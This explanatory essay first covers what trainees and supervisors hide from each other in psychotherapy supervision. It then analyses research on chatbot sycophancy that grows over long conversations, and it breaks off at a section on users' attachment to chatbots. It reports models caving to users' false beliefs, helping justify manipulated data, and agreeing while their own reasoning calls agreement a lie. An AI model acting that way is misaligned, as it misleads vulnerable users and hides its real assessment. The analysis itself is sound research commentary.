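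Most of the research concerns deliberate withholding, because people can only report omissions they know of. In 1996 Ladany and colleagues asked trainees in clinical and counselling psychology what they had withheld from a supervisor and why. According to Cook, Welfare and Romero, 97.2% had withheld something. Apostol, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Contributory Factors to Self-Disclosure in Clinical Supervision*, add that the trainees reported about eight instances each over an average of 15 supervision sessions, and about 44% had hidden a clinical mistake, such as forgetting to follow up a referral.

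Ladany's trainees most often hid a negative opinion of their supervisor. *Supervisees' experience of non-disclosure in psychotherapy supervision* (Žvelc and Žvelc, 2021) reports that 90% of them gave at least one example of this. Personal matters and clinical mistakes came next. Countertransference was further down the list, and positive reactions to clients were lower still. But Ladany and colleagues defined countertransference narrowly. Their category included seeing oneself as similar to the client, but they counted attraction and negative reactions to clients separately. Under Kernberg's wide definition, all of these would be countertransference, and it would rank higher.

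The trainees most often withheld something because it seemed unimportant or too personal, because they felt ashamed or anxious about it, or because they had a poor relationship with the supervisor. Deciding that something is unimportant is a judgment about the case, and a blind spot can distort that judgment too. If someone asked Ruth why she never mentioned Martin's long sessions, she would probably say that they didn't seem worth mentioning. In a survey, this would count as withholding, although she has nothing to hide.

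In 2010, Mehr and colleagues asked 204 trainees about their most recent supervision session. In that session, 84.3% had withheld something from their supervisor, and the average was 2.68 items. They mainly did so to look good, out of deference to the supervisor, or for fear of the consequences. Trainees who rated the supervisory relationship more highly withheld less, and more anxious trainees withheld more. A poor relationship may lead trainees to withhold more, though withholding may also damage the relationship.

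These rates depend heavily on how researchers ask. Mehr's team showed trainees six categories of withheld material with examples, which probably reminded them of small omissions. Žvelc and Žvelc asked 50 supervisees in Slovenia an open question straight after supervision, and found withholding in only 21% of sessions. Some of these supervisees were experienced therapists. Their own supervisors had passed on the questionnaire, so people in strained relationships may have been less likely to take part. When Cook and colleagues asked 110 trainee counsellors about withholding something they considered significant, 60% described having done so with their current supervisor. Nearly all trainees seem to withhold something, and a smaller majority seem to withhold something they think matters.

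There is also evidence that trainees are fairly honest about their feelings. Farber and Coren (2015), in *Discrepancies Between Beginning Psychotherapists' Clinical Self-Perceptions and Their Presentation to Supervisors*, asked 133 trainees to compare how they felt and behaved with clients with what they told their supervisors. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no difference, the largest average gap was for anxiety, at 4.68. Trainees also slightly under-reported being protective (4.46) and compassionate (4.36). Ruth feels this way about Martin, and a therapist might play down such feelings for fear of sounding unprofessional. But these are averages, so a few trainees could still be hiding a great deal, and the study covers only feelings that trainees recognise in themselves.

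Supervisees can withhold important information even when they have a good relationship with their supervisor. For *Predoctoral Interns' Nondisclosure in Supervision*, Hess, Knox and colleagues (2008) interviewed 14 interns about something important they had not told a supervisor. Eight described the relationship as good, and they had typically withheld clinical matters, including countertransference. One of them, Pat, called his supervisor one of the best he had ever had. He liked one client so much that he wanted him as a friend and did not want to "let go", but he did not say so because he was afraid his supervisor would think he had trouble with boundaries. He later felt that the therapy had suffered because nobody had advised him on how to handle the client's wish for a friendship.

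Pat said it would have been easier to tell his supervisor if the supervisor had asked. In Mehr's study, 83% of the supervisees withheld passively, meaning that neither they nor the supervisor brought the subject up. Supervisors could therefore learn more by asking, as long as they take the answer seriously. Another intern, Alex, stopped raising countertransference because her supervisor dismissed it.

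Supervisors can also talk about their own mistakes. In *Safety in Clinical Supervision*, Vandette, Burns and Shesko (2019) describe a supervisor who told a trainee that she had once tried to rescue a distressed client by adding sessions during the week, and had later realised that the client resembled a member of her family. The trainee said that such stories made her own reactions seem normal and encouraged her to reflect on them. If Ruth's supervisor told her a story like this, Ruth might think of Martin, even though she had not been hiding him from her supervisor.

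### What recordings can and can't solve

A complete recording solves much of the problem of unnoticed behaviour, such as Ruth's overruns. It also makes events harder to hide, since a therapist can't leave out a clumsy remark. But feelings can stay hidden, and Pat's supervisor might have listened to every session and heard only a friendly therapist. Recordings of therapy would also reveal little about what trainees hide most, their opinion of the supervisor, although a trainee who has lost faith in a supervisor may stop bringing difficult cases.

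Apostol and colleagues note that recording isn't always feasible and that many supervisors don't use it routinely. It is also unclear whether direct access improves results. *The effects of clinical supervision on supervisees and patient outcomes in psychotherapy* (Schreyer, Leithner and colleagues, 2025) cites two reviews that found live supervision about as effective as other kinds. If filtered accounts were the main obstacle, live supervision should have an advantage. But most of this research concerns cognitive behavioural therapy, and some of the comparison groups also used recordings.

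With a recording, the supervisor also decides which parts to play and which moments matter, and her own feelings can affect both decisions.

### The supervisor's own feelings

Supervisors have countertransference too, towards the therapist as well as the client. For *Supervisor countertransference*, Ladany and colleagues (2000) interviewed 11 supervisors about a time when they had experienced it towards an intern. All of them traced the reaction to both the intern's manner and their own unresolved issues. Most had dealt with it by talking to colleagues, and most had received little or no training in how to handle it. The interviews covered only reactions that the supervisors had noticed, not those they had missed.

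The analyst Arden Rothstein chaired the committee that reviewed trainees' progress at a New York psychoanalytic institute. In *The Inevitability of Countertransferential and Other Personal Responses in Psychoanalytic Education*, Rothstein (2026) describes how liking and self-interest can affect a supervisor's judgment. Some supervisors have favourites and try to escort them through training. Some treat a trainee's success as proof of their own skill, so they find it hard to say when a trainee is making little progress. Rothstein also cites Buechler's point that a supervisor who wants many trainees to choose him has a reason not to write critical reports.

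A supervisor may also notice a problem and say nothing. As a trainee, Rothstein became pregnant while treating a patient. Her supervisor, a respected senior analyst, apparently thought she had not dealt adequately with the patient's reactions to the pregnancy, but he didn't tell her. She heard about it from her adviser more than six months after the birth, too late to use it to help the patient.

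When Rothstein's institute later required supervisors to share their written reports in full, some objected that direct criticism would damage the supervisory relationship. They had a point, since trainees who feel unsafe may disclose less. But a supervisor who withholds criticism to protect the relationship is doing what Ruth does when she lets Martin stay because she can't bear to disappoint him.

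Rothstein suggests warning signs, such as a supervisor who can't apply her usual standards to one trainee, is reluctant to speak frankly to the trainee, or writes a vague report that mentions only strengths. These signs come from clinical experience, discussions among supervisors and committee work. Rothstein doesn't report how often they accompany a mistaken assessment, and a short, glowing report may describe a good trainee.

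Ruth is qualified, so her supervisor doesn't have to decide whether to fail her. But suppose Ruth pays for supervision and can go elsewhere. Suppose also that she is punctual, thoughtful and grateful for advice, and that her supervisor looks forward to their meetings. The supervisor would then have some of the same reasons for avoiding an awkward question about Martin as Ruth has for not ending his sessions.

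### When both people have the same blind spot

A therapist and supervisor with the same training can share a blind spot even if they have no strong feelings about each other. Suppose Ruth and her supervisor learned at the same institute that a therapist should never hurry a grieving client. The supervisor could listen to all 75 minutes and hear only good care. She would have all the information she needed, but their training would have given neither woman a reason to ask what the extra time was for.

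People may find such an assumption hard to question if they have never put it into words. Rothstein reports that the analyst David Tuckett found that supervising analysts at an international meeting could rarely state the criteria they used to decide whether a trainee was ready to graduate. Deference can also make opinions converge. At Rothstein's institute, advisers who review a trainee's progress may be reluctant to contradict a senior supervisor whom they admired during their own training. A committee's opinions may then seem independent when several members are deferring to one person. Qualified therapists can produce a similar effect by choosing supervisors who already agree with them.

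A supervisor helps less the more her blind spots overlap with Ruth's, and if they overlap completely, she doesn't help at all. Suppose each would miss 30 of every 100 problems, even if the supervisor had the full facts.

| How their misses overlap | Problems that both miss, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The supervisor's misses are unrelated to Ruth's | 9 |
| The supervisor misses 20 of the 30 that Ruth misses | 20 |
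| The supervisor misses all 30 that Ruth misses | 30 |

If Ruth and her supervisor miss problems independently, the supervisor overlooks 30% of the 30 that Ruth missed, which leaves 9. If they miss the same problems, supervision catches none of Ruth's 30, even though the supervisor is just as good at finding problems in general. The number left over is the number Ruth missed multiplied by the share of those that the supervisor also misses, so the supervisor's overall ability matters only as far as it affects that share.

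A less able outsider can therefore be more useful than a better supervisor from the same school. If a colleague misses half of all problems, whether or not Ruth has noticed them, the two of them together would miss 15 out of 100, compared with 20 for Ruth and the supervisor who shares most of her blind spots. But the colleague may also object to sound parts of Ruth's way of working, and these false alarms take time and can undermine a good treatment.

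A supervisor from a different school does not necessarily make different errors, either. A cognitive behavioural supervisor might question a belief about grief that Ruth's own institute takes for granted. But in the survey by Betan and colleagues, therapists' emotional responses to patients did not depend on their theoretical orientation, so that supervisor might be just as charmed by Martin. To find out whether two supervisors miss different things, someone would have to give them the same sessions and compare what each overlooked.

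### Who supervises the supervisor?

Supervisors are biased too, but a supervisor can still detect a therapist's bias if her own is different enough that their errors don't coincide. Ruth's supervisor could be sentimental about children and impatient with anxious students, and still see that Martin's sessions run long. The regress objection is that if a therapist needs a supervisor because she can't see her own bias, the supervisor needs one for the same reason, and so on without end. This depends on the assumption that only an unbiased person can detect someone else's bias, which would make supervision useless, because nobody is unbiased.

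More readers can help, but each adds less than the one before. If Ruth and her supervisor each independently miss 30% of problems, they will both miss 9 out of 100. A third independent reader with the same miss rate would reduce that to 2.7, and a fourth to about 0.8. Eventually, too few problems remain to justify another reader. It is harder to find readers whose blind spots are independent. If everyone in the profession overlooks the same 5 problems, adding colleagues will not bring the total below 5.

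Rothstein recommends a "third", meaning consultation about the supervision itself, such as a study group of supervisors or a committee. Her main example is a trainee she calls Dr C, who had four supervisors. One of them, Dr T, was a senior man near the end of his career. He praised all of Dr C's abilities, although the patient whose treatment he supervised had left after 12 months. Two women who supervised Dr C thought her interpretations were too general. Dr T noticed that the male supervisors were more favourable than the female ones, and attributed the women's criticisms to their countertransference.

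Dr C's adviser read all the reports and noticed that the women had followed her work for four and five years, while the men had seen only 7 to 12 months of treatments that ended early. The weaknesses might show only later in an analysis. Because the supervisor's sex and the length of the treatment varied together in these four cases, the reports could not show which explanation was right. A committee member then proposed that Dr T supervise Dr C on the longer case that one of the women had been supervising. If being male explained his enthusiasm, he should have stayed enthusiastic. Instead, he eventually saw the same problems as the women, and Dr C worked on them for several years before she graduated.

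One man's change of mind isn't conclusive, since he may also have been giving way to the committee. But the adviser had information that Dr T lacked, and because the committee arranged for Dr T to see it himself, nobody had to find an unbiased judge or win an argument about whose unconscious was at fault.

Rothstein writes that committees are "not immune" to personal reactions, and that a common one is the wish to keep trainees happy, which tempts members to bend the requirements. If the supervisor, the adviser and the committee all want to please the same trainee, adding more people in those roles won't help much. An institute might do better to ask one outside reader who has never met the trainee and won't have to work with her afterwards.

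### Whether supervision helps clients

The evidence that supervision improves clients' results is thin. Schreyer and colleagues found 32 studies of its effects on therapists or patients and could combine 13 of them in meta-analyses. Across nine comparisons, patients whose therapists received the supervision being studied had slightly fewer symptoms than patients in the comparison groups. The difference, about a quarter of a standard deviation (g = −0.24, 95% confidence interval −0.48 to 0.00), was not statistically significant. In three of these comparisons, the comparison group also received some form of supervision, which makes a difference harder to detect. Only three of the 32 studies had a low risk of bias.

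No study seems to have tested directly whether supervisors catch countertransference that therapists miss. In Goodyear and Sera (2024), *Supervisees' perspectives on countertransference-focused practices and processes in clinical supervision*, 78 supervisees rated supervisors as less effective if they ignored countertransference entirely, but supervisees can't report a reaction that neither they nor their supervisor noticed. A dissertation, *Countertransference in Therapy and Supervision*, comes closer. Over eight months, six supervisors and four therapists were interviewed after every session about the thoughts and feelings that had helped or hindered their work. The 84 interviews about supervision and 182 about therapy still depend on what people noticed in themselves.

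A direct test could build on Cutler's method of coding recorded sessions. Coders would first identify the reactions missing from the therapist's account. Researchers could then give some supervisors only the account and others the recording as well, and count how many of the missing reactions each group found. They would also have to count each group's false alarms.

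## How chatbots drift towards agreement in long conversations

Suppose Martin tells a chatbot in his first week that his old friends never cared for him. It replies that people often go quiet after a funeral because they don't know what to say, and suggests he ring one of them. Three months later he types the same sentence, and the chatbot agrees with him. This looks like sycophantic drift, in which a model becomes more sycophantic as a conversation, or a history with one user, grows longer, but there are other possible explanations. Martin may have made the same complaint forty times since then, and even a model that rarely agrees may do so at least once in that many attempts. The company that runs the chatbot may also have replaced the model with a newer one.

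Researchers usually look for drift by having one model play a user who argues with the model under test, while another model judges the replies. This lets them run hundreds of conversations, but most of the conversations are short. (A turn here means one user message and the model's reply.)

### What happens when a user keeps pushing

In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) used five-turn conversations to test eight models: Claude Fable 5.1, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GLM 5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Grok 4.6 and Kimi K3. The simulated user followed a plan of increasing pressure but adapted it to the model's replies. In one scenario, a user anxious about a performance review kept asking for help to justify manipulating test data. Across 390 scenarios designed to provoke sycophancy, the failure rate ranged from 26% for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

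For each failed conversation, the judge quoted the sentence that showed the failure most clearly. Only 6% of these sentences came from the first reply. The share rose with each later reply, to 17%, 20%, 26% and finally 31%. A test that stopped after one reply would have missed nearly all of them. But the clearest failure isn't always the first. A model that conceded a little in its second reply may have conceded much more in its fifth, so the percentages tend to make failures seem to begin later than they did.

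In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) studied chatbots' opinions on 38 topics, such as abortion, vaccines and free will. They tested Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash, Grok 4.2, Qwen3.5-397B, Kimi K2 Thinking, Mistral Large 3, Llama 4 Maverick, and the Brazilian models Sabiá-4 and Sabiazinho-4. Each conversation was in Portuguese and lasted five turns, with a simulated user who agreed with a claim, disagreed with it or was undecided. Some users asked for the model's opinion, and others only argued their case.

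The researchers then had a judge assess the model's position after every turn in 300 of these conversations. Of the 289 with a valid verdict at each turn, only 31.5% kept the same verdict throughout. When users with an opinion asked for the model's view, it matched theirs in 22% of conversations at the first turn and 71% at the fifth. When they argued without asking, the share that matched rose from 41% to 78%.

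Part of the first increase has little to do with pleasing the user. Models often began by saying that they had no opinions, then took a side under questioning. Even with undecided users, they had taken a side by the fourth turn in 96% of conversations. A model that always ended up stating its own fixed view would match one user in each opposed pair, or about half of all users. The rise from 22% to about 50% could therefore come from models becoming willing to answer, and only the increase beyond that requires them to follow the user.

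*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had the longest conversations, with a simulated user arguing for up to 25 turns. It tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and three versions of Olmo3-7b, a small open model. Half of the 200 opening questions rested on a false assumption and half on a stereotype. The user confidently defended the mistaken belief, never gave in, and had to make a new argument each time. A model "collapsed" if it stated the false belief as a general truth in its own voice, so a partial concession didn't count.

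In one conversation, the user believed that traffic lights detect cars by weighing them. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal. It still firmly maintained this at the ninth turn but agreed with the user at the twelfth. On questions built on a false assumption, the commercial models had given in to the user in 25 to 51% of conversations by turn 5 and in 65 to 97% by turn 25.

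### Repeated exposure or real drift

A model can produce rising totals like these without changing at all. Suppose it has a 3% chance of conceding at every turn. The chance that it never concedes in 25 turns is 0.97 to the 25th power, or about 47%, so it will concede at least once in about 53% of conversations of that length. After five turns the figure is only 14%. A chart of the totals would seem to show the model becoming more likely to concede, although its chance of conceding is the same at turn 25 as at turn 1.

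Whether a chatbot concedes depends partly on chance. When Pulipaka and colleagues ran 100 sycophancy scenarios three times with each of three models, only 49 to 62% of the scenarios received the same verdict all three times, though the overall failure rates hardly changed. If Martin could replay one evening's conversation with the same opening, he might get a different answer about his friends.

For the false-assumption questions, the table shows how often a model gave way at each stage among the conversations where it had not already done so. These rates are calculated from the cumulative totals that Tang and colleagues report. The last three columns exclude questions that a model got wrong at the first turn, because it had no correct answer to abandon.

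| Model | Wrong at turn 1 | Wrong or collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 25 | Average chance per turn, turns 2–5 | Turns 6–10 | Turns 11–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 45% | 65% | 6.5% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 62% | 74% | 12.1% | 8.1% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 76% | 92% | 14.1% | 13.7% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 93% | 97% | 15.0% | 32.2% | 5.5% |

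If models became steadily more willing to concede, their chance of conceding on each turn should rise. It rose only for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and only between the first and second stages. For the other three models it stayed level or fell, and by the last stage all four were conceding less often per turn than at the start. The totals alone are therefore poor evidence of drift.

They don't rule it out either. The questions on which a model is easiest to move drop out first, leaving those it answers most firmly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 20% chance per turn of conceding on half of the questions and a 1% chance on the rest. The average for the remaining questions will start near 10% and fall towards 1%, even though the model hasn't changed. A fall like this could hide a real increase in the model's willingness to concede.

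The simulated user is a further problem, because the pressure usually grows with the conversation. Nogueira and colleagues told theirs to escalate over five turns to a final attempt at maximum pressure, so a model that agrees at turn 5 may be responding to the stronger pressure rather than the longer history. Tang and colleagues showed how much the pressure matters by testing DeepSeek V4 Pro with different simulated users. By turn 5, the model had collapsed in 20% of conversations with fixed scripts and 50% with an adaptive user. Across six models, the model's position weakened on 44% of the turns where the user appealed to emotion, compared with 20% where the user appealed to logic. Martin, who is lonely and grieving, would often appeal to emotion without intending to.

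The FIGS results also suggest that pressure explains much of the timing. When a model gave way to insistence, the quoted sentence came from the first reply only 2% of the time, as expected, since the user hadn't yet insisted on anything. Forming a first judgment that already favours the user is a failure that needs no insistence, and its quotes were spread much more evenly across the five replies, at 17%, 18%, 16%, 21% and 28%. The last figure may be high because a model often repeats a biased judgment more strongly as the user goes on, and the judge then quotes the stronger version.

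A simpler experiment, in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026), compared questioning a model's answer with telling it the answer was wrong. Six older models (GPT-4.1, o3, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1) judged whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine. They changed 4 to 11% of their answers after a neutral "Are you sure?" and 15.5 to 34% when the user said they were wrong. Most of the effect therefore came from the contradiction, although a second question alone caused some of it. The exact effect on accuracy is uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. On average, 19.4% of answers went from right to wrong and 6.1% from wrong to right, which should lower accuracy by about 13 points, but Jittham reports a fall of 6.3 points.

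To show real drift, researchers would have to put the same question to the same version of a model after histories of different lengths. They could send Martin's sentence about his friends with no history, after a week of his messages and after three months of them, and generate a hundred replies in each case. If the model agreed in 3 replies out of 100 with no history and in 30 after three months, repeated chances to agree couldn't explain the difference, because each reply would be a single attempt. They would also need to test a history of equal length from somebody with other concerns. If that raised agreement just as much, the cause would be length. If only Martin's history did, the cause would be something in what he and the chatbot had written.

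### Training on human ratings

The oldest explanation for sycophancy is that chatbots learn it in training. Developers ask people which of two replies they prefer, train a second model to predict those preferences, and then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score well with that model. If people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree. Ruth's situation is somewhat similar, since Martin thanks her for the extra time and would not thank her for ending the session.

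In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its model GPT-4o after users complained that it praised and agreed with them too much. Jittham reports that this version validated obviously false claims and reinforced worrying beliefs, and that OpenAI publicly acknowledged the problem and corrected it within weeks. Jittham attributes the behaviour to optimising the model too strongly for agreement. The episode shows that sycophancy can change noticeably between versions of a model, but it isn't evidence of drift within a conversation, because a new version can be more sycophantic from the first message.

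Some experiments do support a role for training. Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), cited by Tang and colleagues, found that training models to be warmer made them more likely to endorse users' false beliefs, especially when users expressed emotion. In a 2025 study by Hong and colleagues, cited by Nogueira and colleagues, training models to be helpful assistants increased their sycophancy in conversations of several turns, while making the models larger reduced it.

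Human ratings can't be the only source of sycophancy, though, because it also appears in models trained with feedback based on written principles, as Ko and Geiping (2026) point out in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*. Pulipaka and colleagues add that developers can filter their training data carefully and still end up with a sycophantic model. Tang and colleagues tested Olmo3-7b, whose developers publish versions from before and after this later training. On the stereotype questions, the earlier version collapsed in 8% of conversations and the two later versions in 44% and 62%. But the earlier version often just repeated a fixed reply, so its low figure doesn't show that it resisted the user.

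Such training explains why a model tends to agree at all. For it to agree more in the third month than in the first week, something in the conversation must also change.

### Earlier replies

A model has no separate record of its assessment of Martin's friends, but its context includes its own earlier replies. If it wrote on Monday that his friends "could have done more", Tuesday's reply builds partly on that sentence, and a slightly stronger statement may be the most natural continuation. Small concessions could add up this way, much as Ruth's ten extra minutes became twenty-five.

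The conceptual paper *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) develops this idea. A chatbot's reply contains its inference about what the user wants, and its next inference draws on that reply. Over time, the replies depend more on the accumulated history and less on the user's latest message. In Yao's main example, a tired user says repeatedly that he doesn't want to finish a report, but the chatbot has inferred that his job matters to him and keeps urging him to write it. If the mechanism is real, it could make a chatbot stubborn as easily as sycophantic, depending on what it inferred early on.

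The evidence that concessions accumulate is weak. Tang and colleagues scored how firmly the model held its position at each turn and found that a decline in the score did not reliably predict a later collapse. Some models gave ground and then returned to the correct answer. If each concession made the next one easier, a decline should have been a more reliable predictor. Researchers could test this directly by taking a conversation in which the model made a small concession, replacing that reply with a firm but friendly one, leaving the user's messages unchanged, and comparing what the model wrote next.

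Tang and colleagues also looked at the reasoning that some models write out before they reply. At the turn where a model collapsed, this reasoning still contained the correct position in 50 to 89% of cases, depending on the model and question type. In the conversation about traffic lights, the model wrote in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie and planned to include a correction, but left it out of the reply. So in many cases the model hadn't lost track of the correct answer as false statements accumulated. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model chooses to please the user, but this goes further than the evidence, since written reasoning need not reflect everything that produced a reply.

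### Instructions that lose weight

A chatbot's context usually begins with instructions from the company that runs it, such as to be accurate and not to flatter. These stay the same length while the conversation grows, so 300 words of instructions make up half of the text after 300 words of conversation and 1% after about 30,000. The model divides its "attention", the numerical weight each part of the text has in producing the next word, across all of this text, though not simply in proportion to length. Li and colleagues (2024) proposed that instructions receive less attention as the conversation grows. In their tests, two copies of LLaMA-2-70B, an older model, moved noticeably away from their instructions within eight rounds of talking to each other.

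If this explanation is right, repeating the instructions should help. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 1,200 conversations with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. In each conversation, the model wrote 14 messages as a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) telling a friend about the school day. Judges rated the student's symptoms after every four messages in the conversation, because models tend to stop showing them as it goes on. Repeating the full instructions slowed this drift by 35 to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22 to 27%.

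These results partly support the explanation. Repeating the instructions gave the models no new information, so the reduction in drift suggests that the original text had lost some of its influence. Most of the drift remained, but each repetition applied to only one reply, and a permanent reminder might have done more. In the most successful method, another model compared the student's recent behaviour with its earlier behaviour and wrote a specific correction, which reduced drift by 87%. This resembles a supervisor's comment on a recording, but the correction also gave the model new information, so the result is weaker evidence that the instructions had faded.

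A model can stop acting like a distracted student without becoming more agreeable to its user. FIGS is more relevant because Pulipaka and colleagues also ran their scenarios with an instruction to put accuracy first. With that instruction, all eight models failed much less often. If it had faded quickly, the remaining failures should have shifted towards the end of the conversation. They shifted only slightly, with 63% in the last two replies compared with 57% under the ordinary instructions. Five turns may be too few for instructions to fade, so this result doesn't show what happens after five hundred.

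### Stored memory of the user

Many chatbots keep notes about a user and add them to the context of later conversations. Martin's chatbot might record that he is a widower, that he likes gentle replies, and that his friends abandoned him. The last note would state his complaint as a fact, and the chatbot would start each evening's conversation from that note, without the doubts it had raised in the original conversation.

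*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain and Park, 2025) compared replies produced with and without two weeks of context from 38 real users, which is close to the comparison that could reveal real drift. Agreement generally increased when the model had this context. The largest increases were linked to a stored profile of the user, with a 45% increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The kind of context also mattered. Some models agreed more even when the added text was synthetic and unrelated to the user, which suggests that extra text alone can increase agreement. Jain and Park also measured how far models adopted a user's point of view, and this increased only when a model could correctly infer that view from the context. A chatbot that stores only Martin's appointments may therefore still agree with him more often, but it could adopt his opinion of his friends only if it had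 enough context to infer that opinion.

This is the best experimental support for any explanation that depends on a user's history, because the context could be changed without changing how hard the user pushed. But the effect varied from model to model, and the study included only 38 people. It also compared some context with none, which doesn't show that agreement keeps rising as the context grows. Agreement could jump in the first few days and then level off.

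### Persona drift

Persona drift is a model's gradual departure from the character and conduct it was trained or instructed to keep. Developers train a model to write as a helpful assistant, but it can also write as a villain, a poet or a devoted friend, because it learned from text by and about all of them. A long, intimate conversation may start to read more like one between close friends than a request for help, and the model may continue it in that style.

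Lu and colleagues (2026) found signs of this drift inside models. According to Ko and Geiping, Lu's team identified an "Assistant Axis", a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to how far it is behaving as the usual assistant. Models moved along this axis during long conversations, particularly when the user was emotionally vulnerable or the talk turned to the model itself. Martin's evenings could well include both. However, the finding concerns the model's general character, and a model that leaves its assistant role might become dramatic or hostile rather than sycophantic.

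Ko and Geiping's own experiment shows that a model's conversation partner can influence the direction in which it drifts. They had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns and measured how similar their texts became. When a model debated a copy of itself, it settled into a characteristic style. When it debated a different model, each tended to move towards the other's style. Claude Haiku moved little and strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. No human took part, and much of the change was in style, so the experiment shows only that a model can become more like its conversation partner.

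### Models that resist

Some language models hold their position under argument much better than others, so a tendency to give way is not inevitable. In the persuasion study, Nogueira and colleagues called a model sycophantic on a topic if it ended up agreeing with both the user who supported the claim and the user who opposed it. When users argued their case, the median model was sycophantic on 79% of topics, compared with 8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 24% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Kimi was less sycophantic when users argued than when they asked for its opinion.

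Newer models don't always improve on older ones. Kimi K3, the successor to K2, failed 60% of the sycophancy scenarios in FIGS, the second-highest rate of the eight models. The two studies used different tasks and languages, so this doesn't prove that K3 is worse, but a good result on one test is evidently a poor guide to results on another. Failure rates in FIGS also varied by subject, averaging 57% in scenarios about family and friends and 30% in those about science and technology. Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that this is because technical questions involve facts the model can check, whereas disputes between people rest on softer evidence. Martin's chatbot, for instance, has only his word about what his friends did.

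A chatbot that resists agreeing with users can also fail to support them. Grok 4.6 had the lowest sycophancy rate in FIGS, but in a quarter of the scenarios that tested emotional support it ignored or misrepresented what the user had shared. The instruction to put accuracy first cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy failures from 64% to 7% but raised its failures of support from 5.5% to 42%. A chatbot like this might tell Martin that he has no proof his friends stopped caring, and say nothing about his wife. That would repeat the mistake of Greenson's trainee, who was too careful to ask about a patient's sick baby.

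Accuracy and warmth are compatible. With no special instructions, GPT-6 Astra failed 27% of the sycophancy scenarios and 1% of the support scenarios. When Pulipaka and colleagues wrote instructions that asked for both accuracy and warmth, Astra's sycophancy rate fell to 8% and it failed none of the support scenarios. They had tuned these instructions against their own scoring rules, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere.

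### From 25 turns to several months

If Martin sends 20 messages an evening for three months, he will send about 1,800. That is 360 times as many as the user sends in FIGS and 72 times as many as in the longest conversations in SPINE. Pulipaka and colleagues say their test doesn't cover relationships that last many sessions. Researchers can't estimate the rate for so many messages by extending the curves, because a rate that rises over five turns may level off by fifty or keep rising.

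The tests could overestimate everyday sycophancy as well as underestimate it. Their simulated users never give up, while many real people ask a question once and accept the answer. Pulipaka and colleagues also wrote two versions of every scenario and, if DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed only one, kept that one. Their failure rates therefore describe difficult conversations, not how often an ordinary user meets the problem. But Martin doesn't have to argue to get agreement. He may mention his friends' neglect in passing, night after night, and his growing attachment to the chatbot may change what he tells it.

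Much depends on whether the chatbot stores information from its earlier conversations with Martin. Without stored memory, each conversation begins with only the company's instructions, and three months of use amount to about ninety separate conversations. The short tests might then describe each evening fairly well, and a concession on one evening would affect the next only through Martin. With stored memory, a single concession could enter his profile and influence every later conversation. Repeated exposure makes it likely that the chatbot will eventually agree with him, and real drift could then make the agreement last.

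Developers have the records that could show what happens over longer periods. Jittham cites a 2025 analysis by Anthropic, which makes Claude, and says it found sycophancy that built up over extended conversations, with the model reinforcing users' beliefs and gradually moving towards agreement. Such observations come from real people, but they can't show whether long conversations cause the drift, because people who want agreement may also talk for longer and those who meet resistance may leave early. A company could test this by taking the saved histories of users who consent, cutting each one off after a day, a month and six months, and adding the same new question to every copy. If it used one version of the model throughout, any difference in the answers would have to come from the histories.

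## Attachment between a user and a chatbot

Martin changes too during his three months with the chatbot. He starts to look forward to talking to it, tells it things he has told nobody else, and is upset one evening when the service is down. The attachment that researchers have documented with chatbots is the user's, whereas countertransference concerns the practitioner's feelings. The model writes declarations of affection and pleas to stay, which resemble attachment, but nobody has established whether any feeling accompanies them.

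### The user's attachment

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether a chatbot's manner makes people attached to it. They altered Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern of numbers in its internal activity. Adding the pattern made the model joke, claim experiences of its own and show more interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of the model and asked them to chat with it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

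Each week the participants rated how sad they felt when conversations ended, on a 100-point scale. People with the warmer versions of the chatbot scored about 6 points higher than people with the colder ones. Ratings rose in every group by about 2 points a week, mainly because of a jump in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. At the end they could give up some time to say goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. In a separate trial where people had talked to the model only once, the odds of saying goodbye were about half as high.

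People grew more attached while enjoying the warm versions less. Participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones at the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. They also felt less understood as the weeks passed. Over the month, about 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more but like it less, which Kirk and colleagues regard as a possible early sign of dependence. Some people would show this pattern just from random variation in their ratings, so the comparison between versions is more informative. The researchers estimate that one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one.

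People became most attached to a moderately warm version of the model, and stronger displays of emotion put them off. Access to earlier chats made little difference to most measures, although it made people see the model as slightly more like a friend.

### When the user tries to leave

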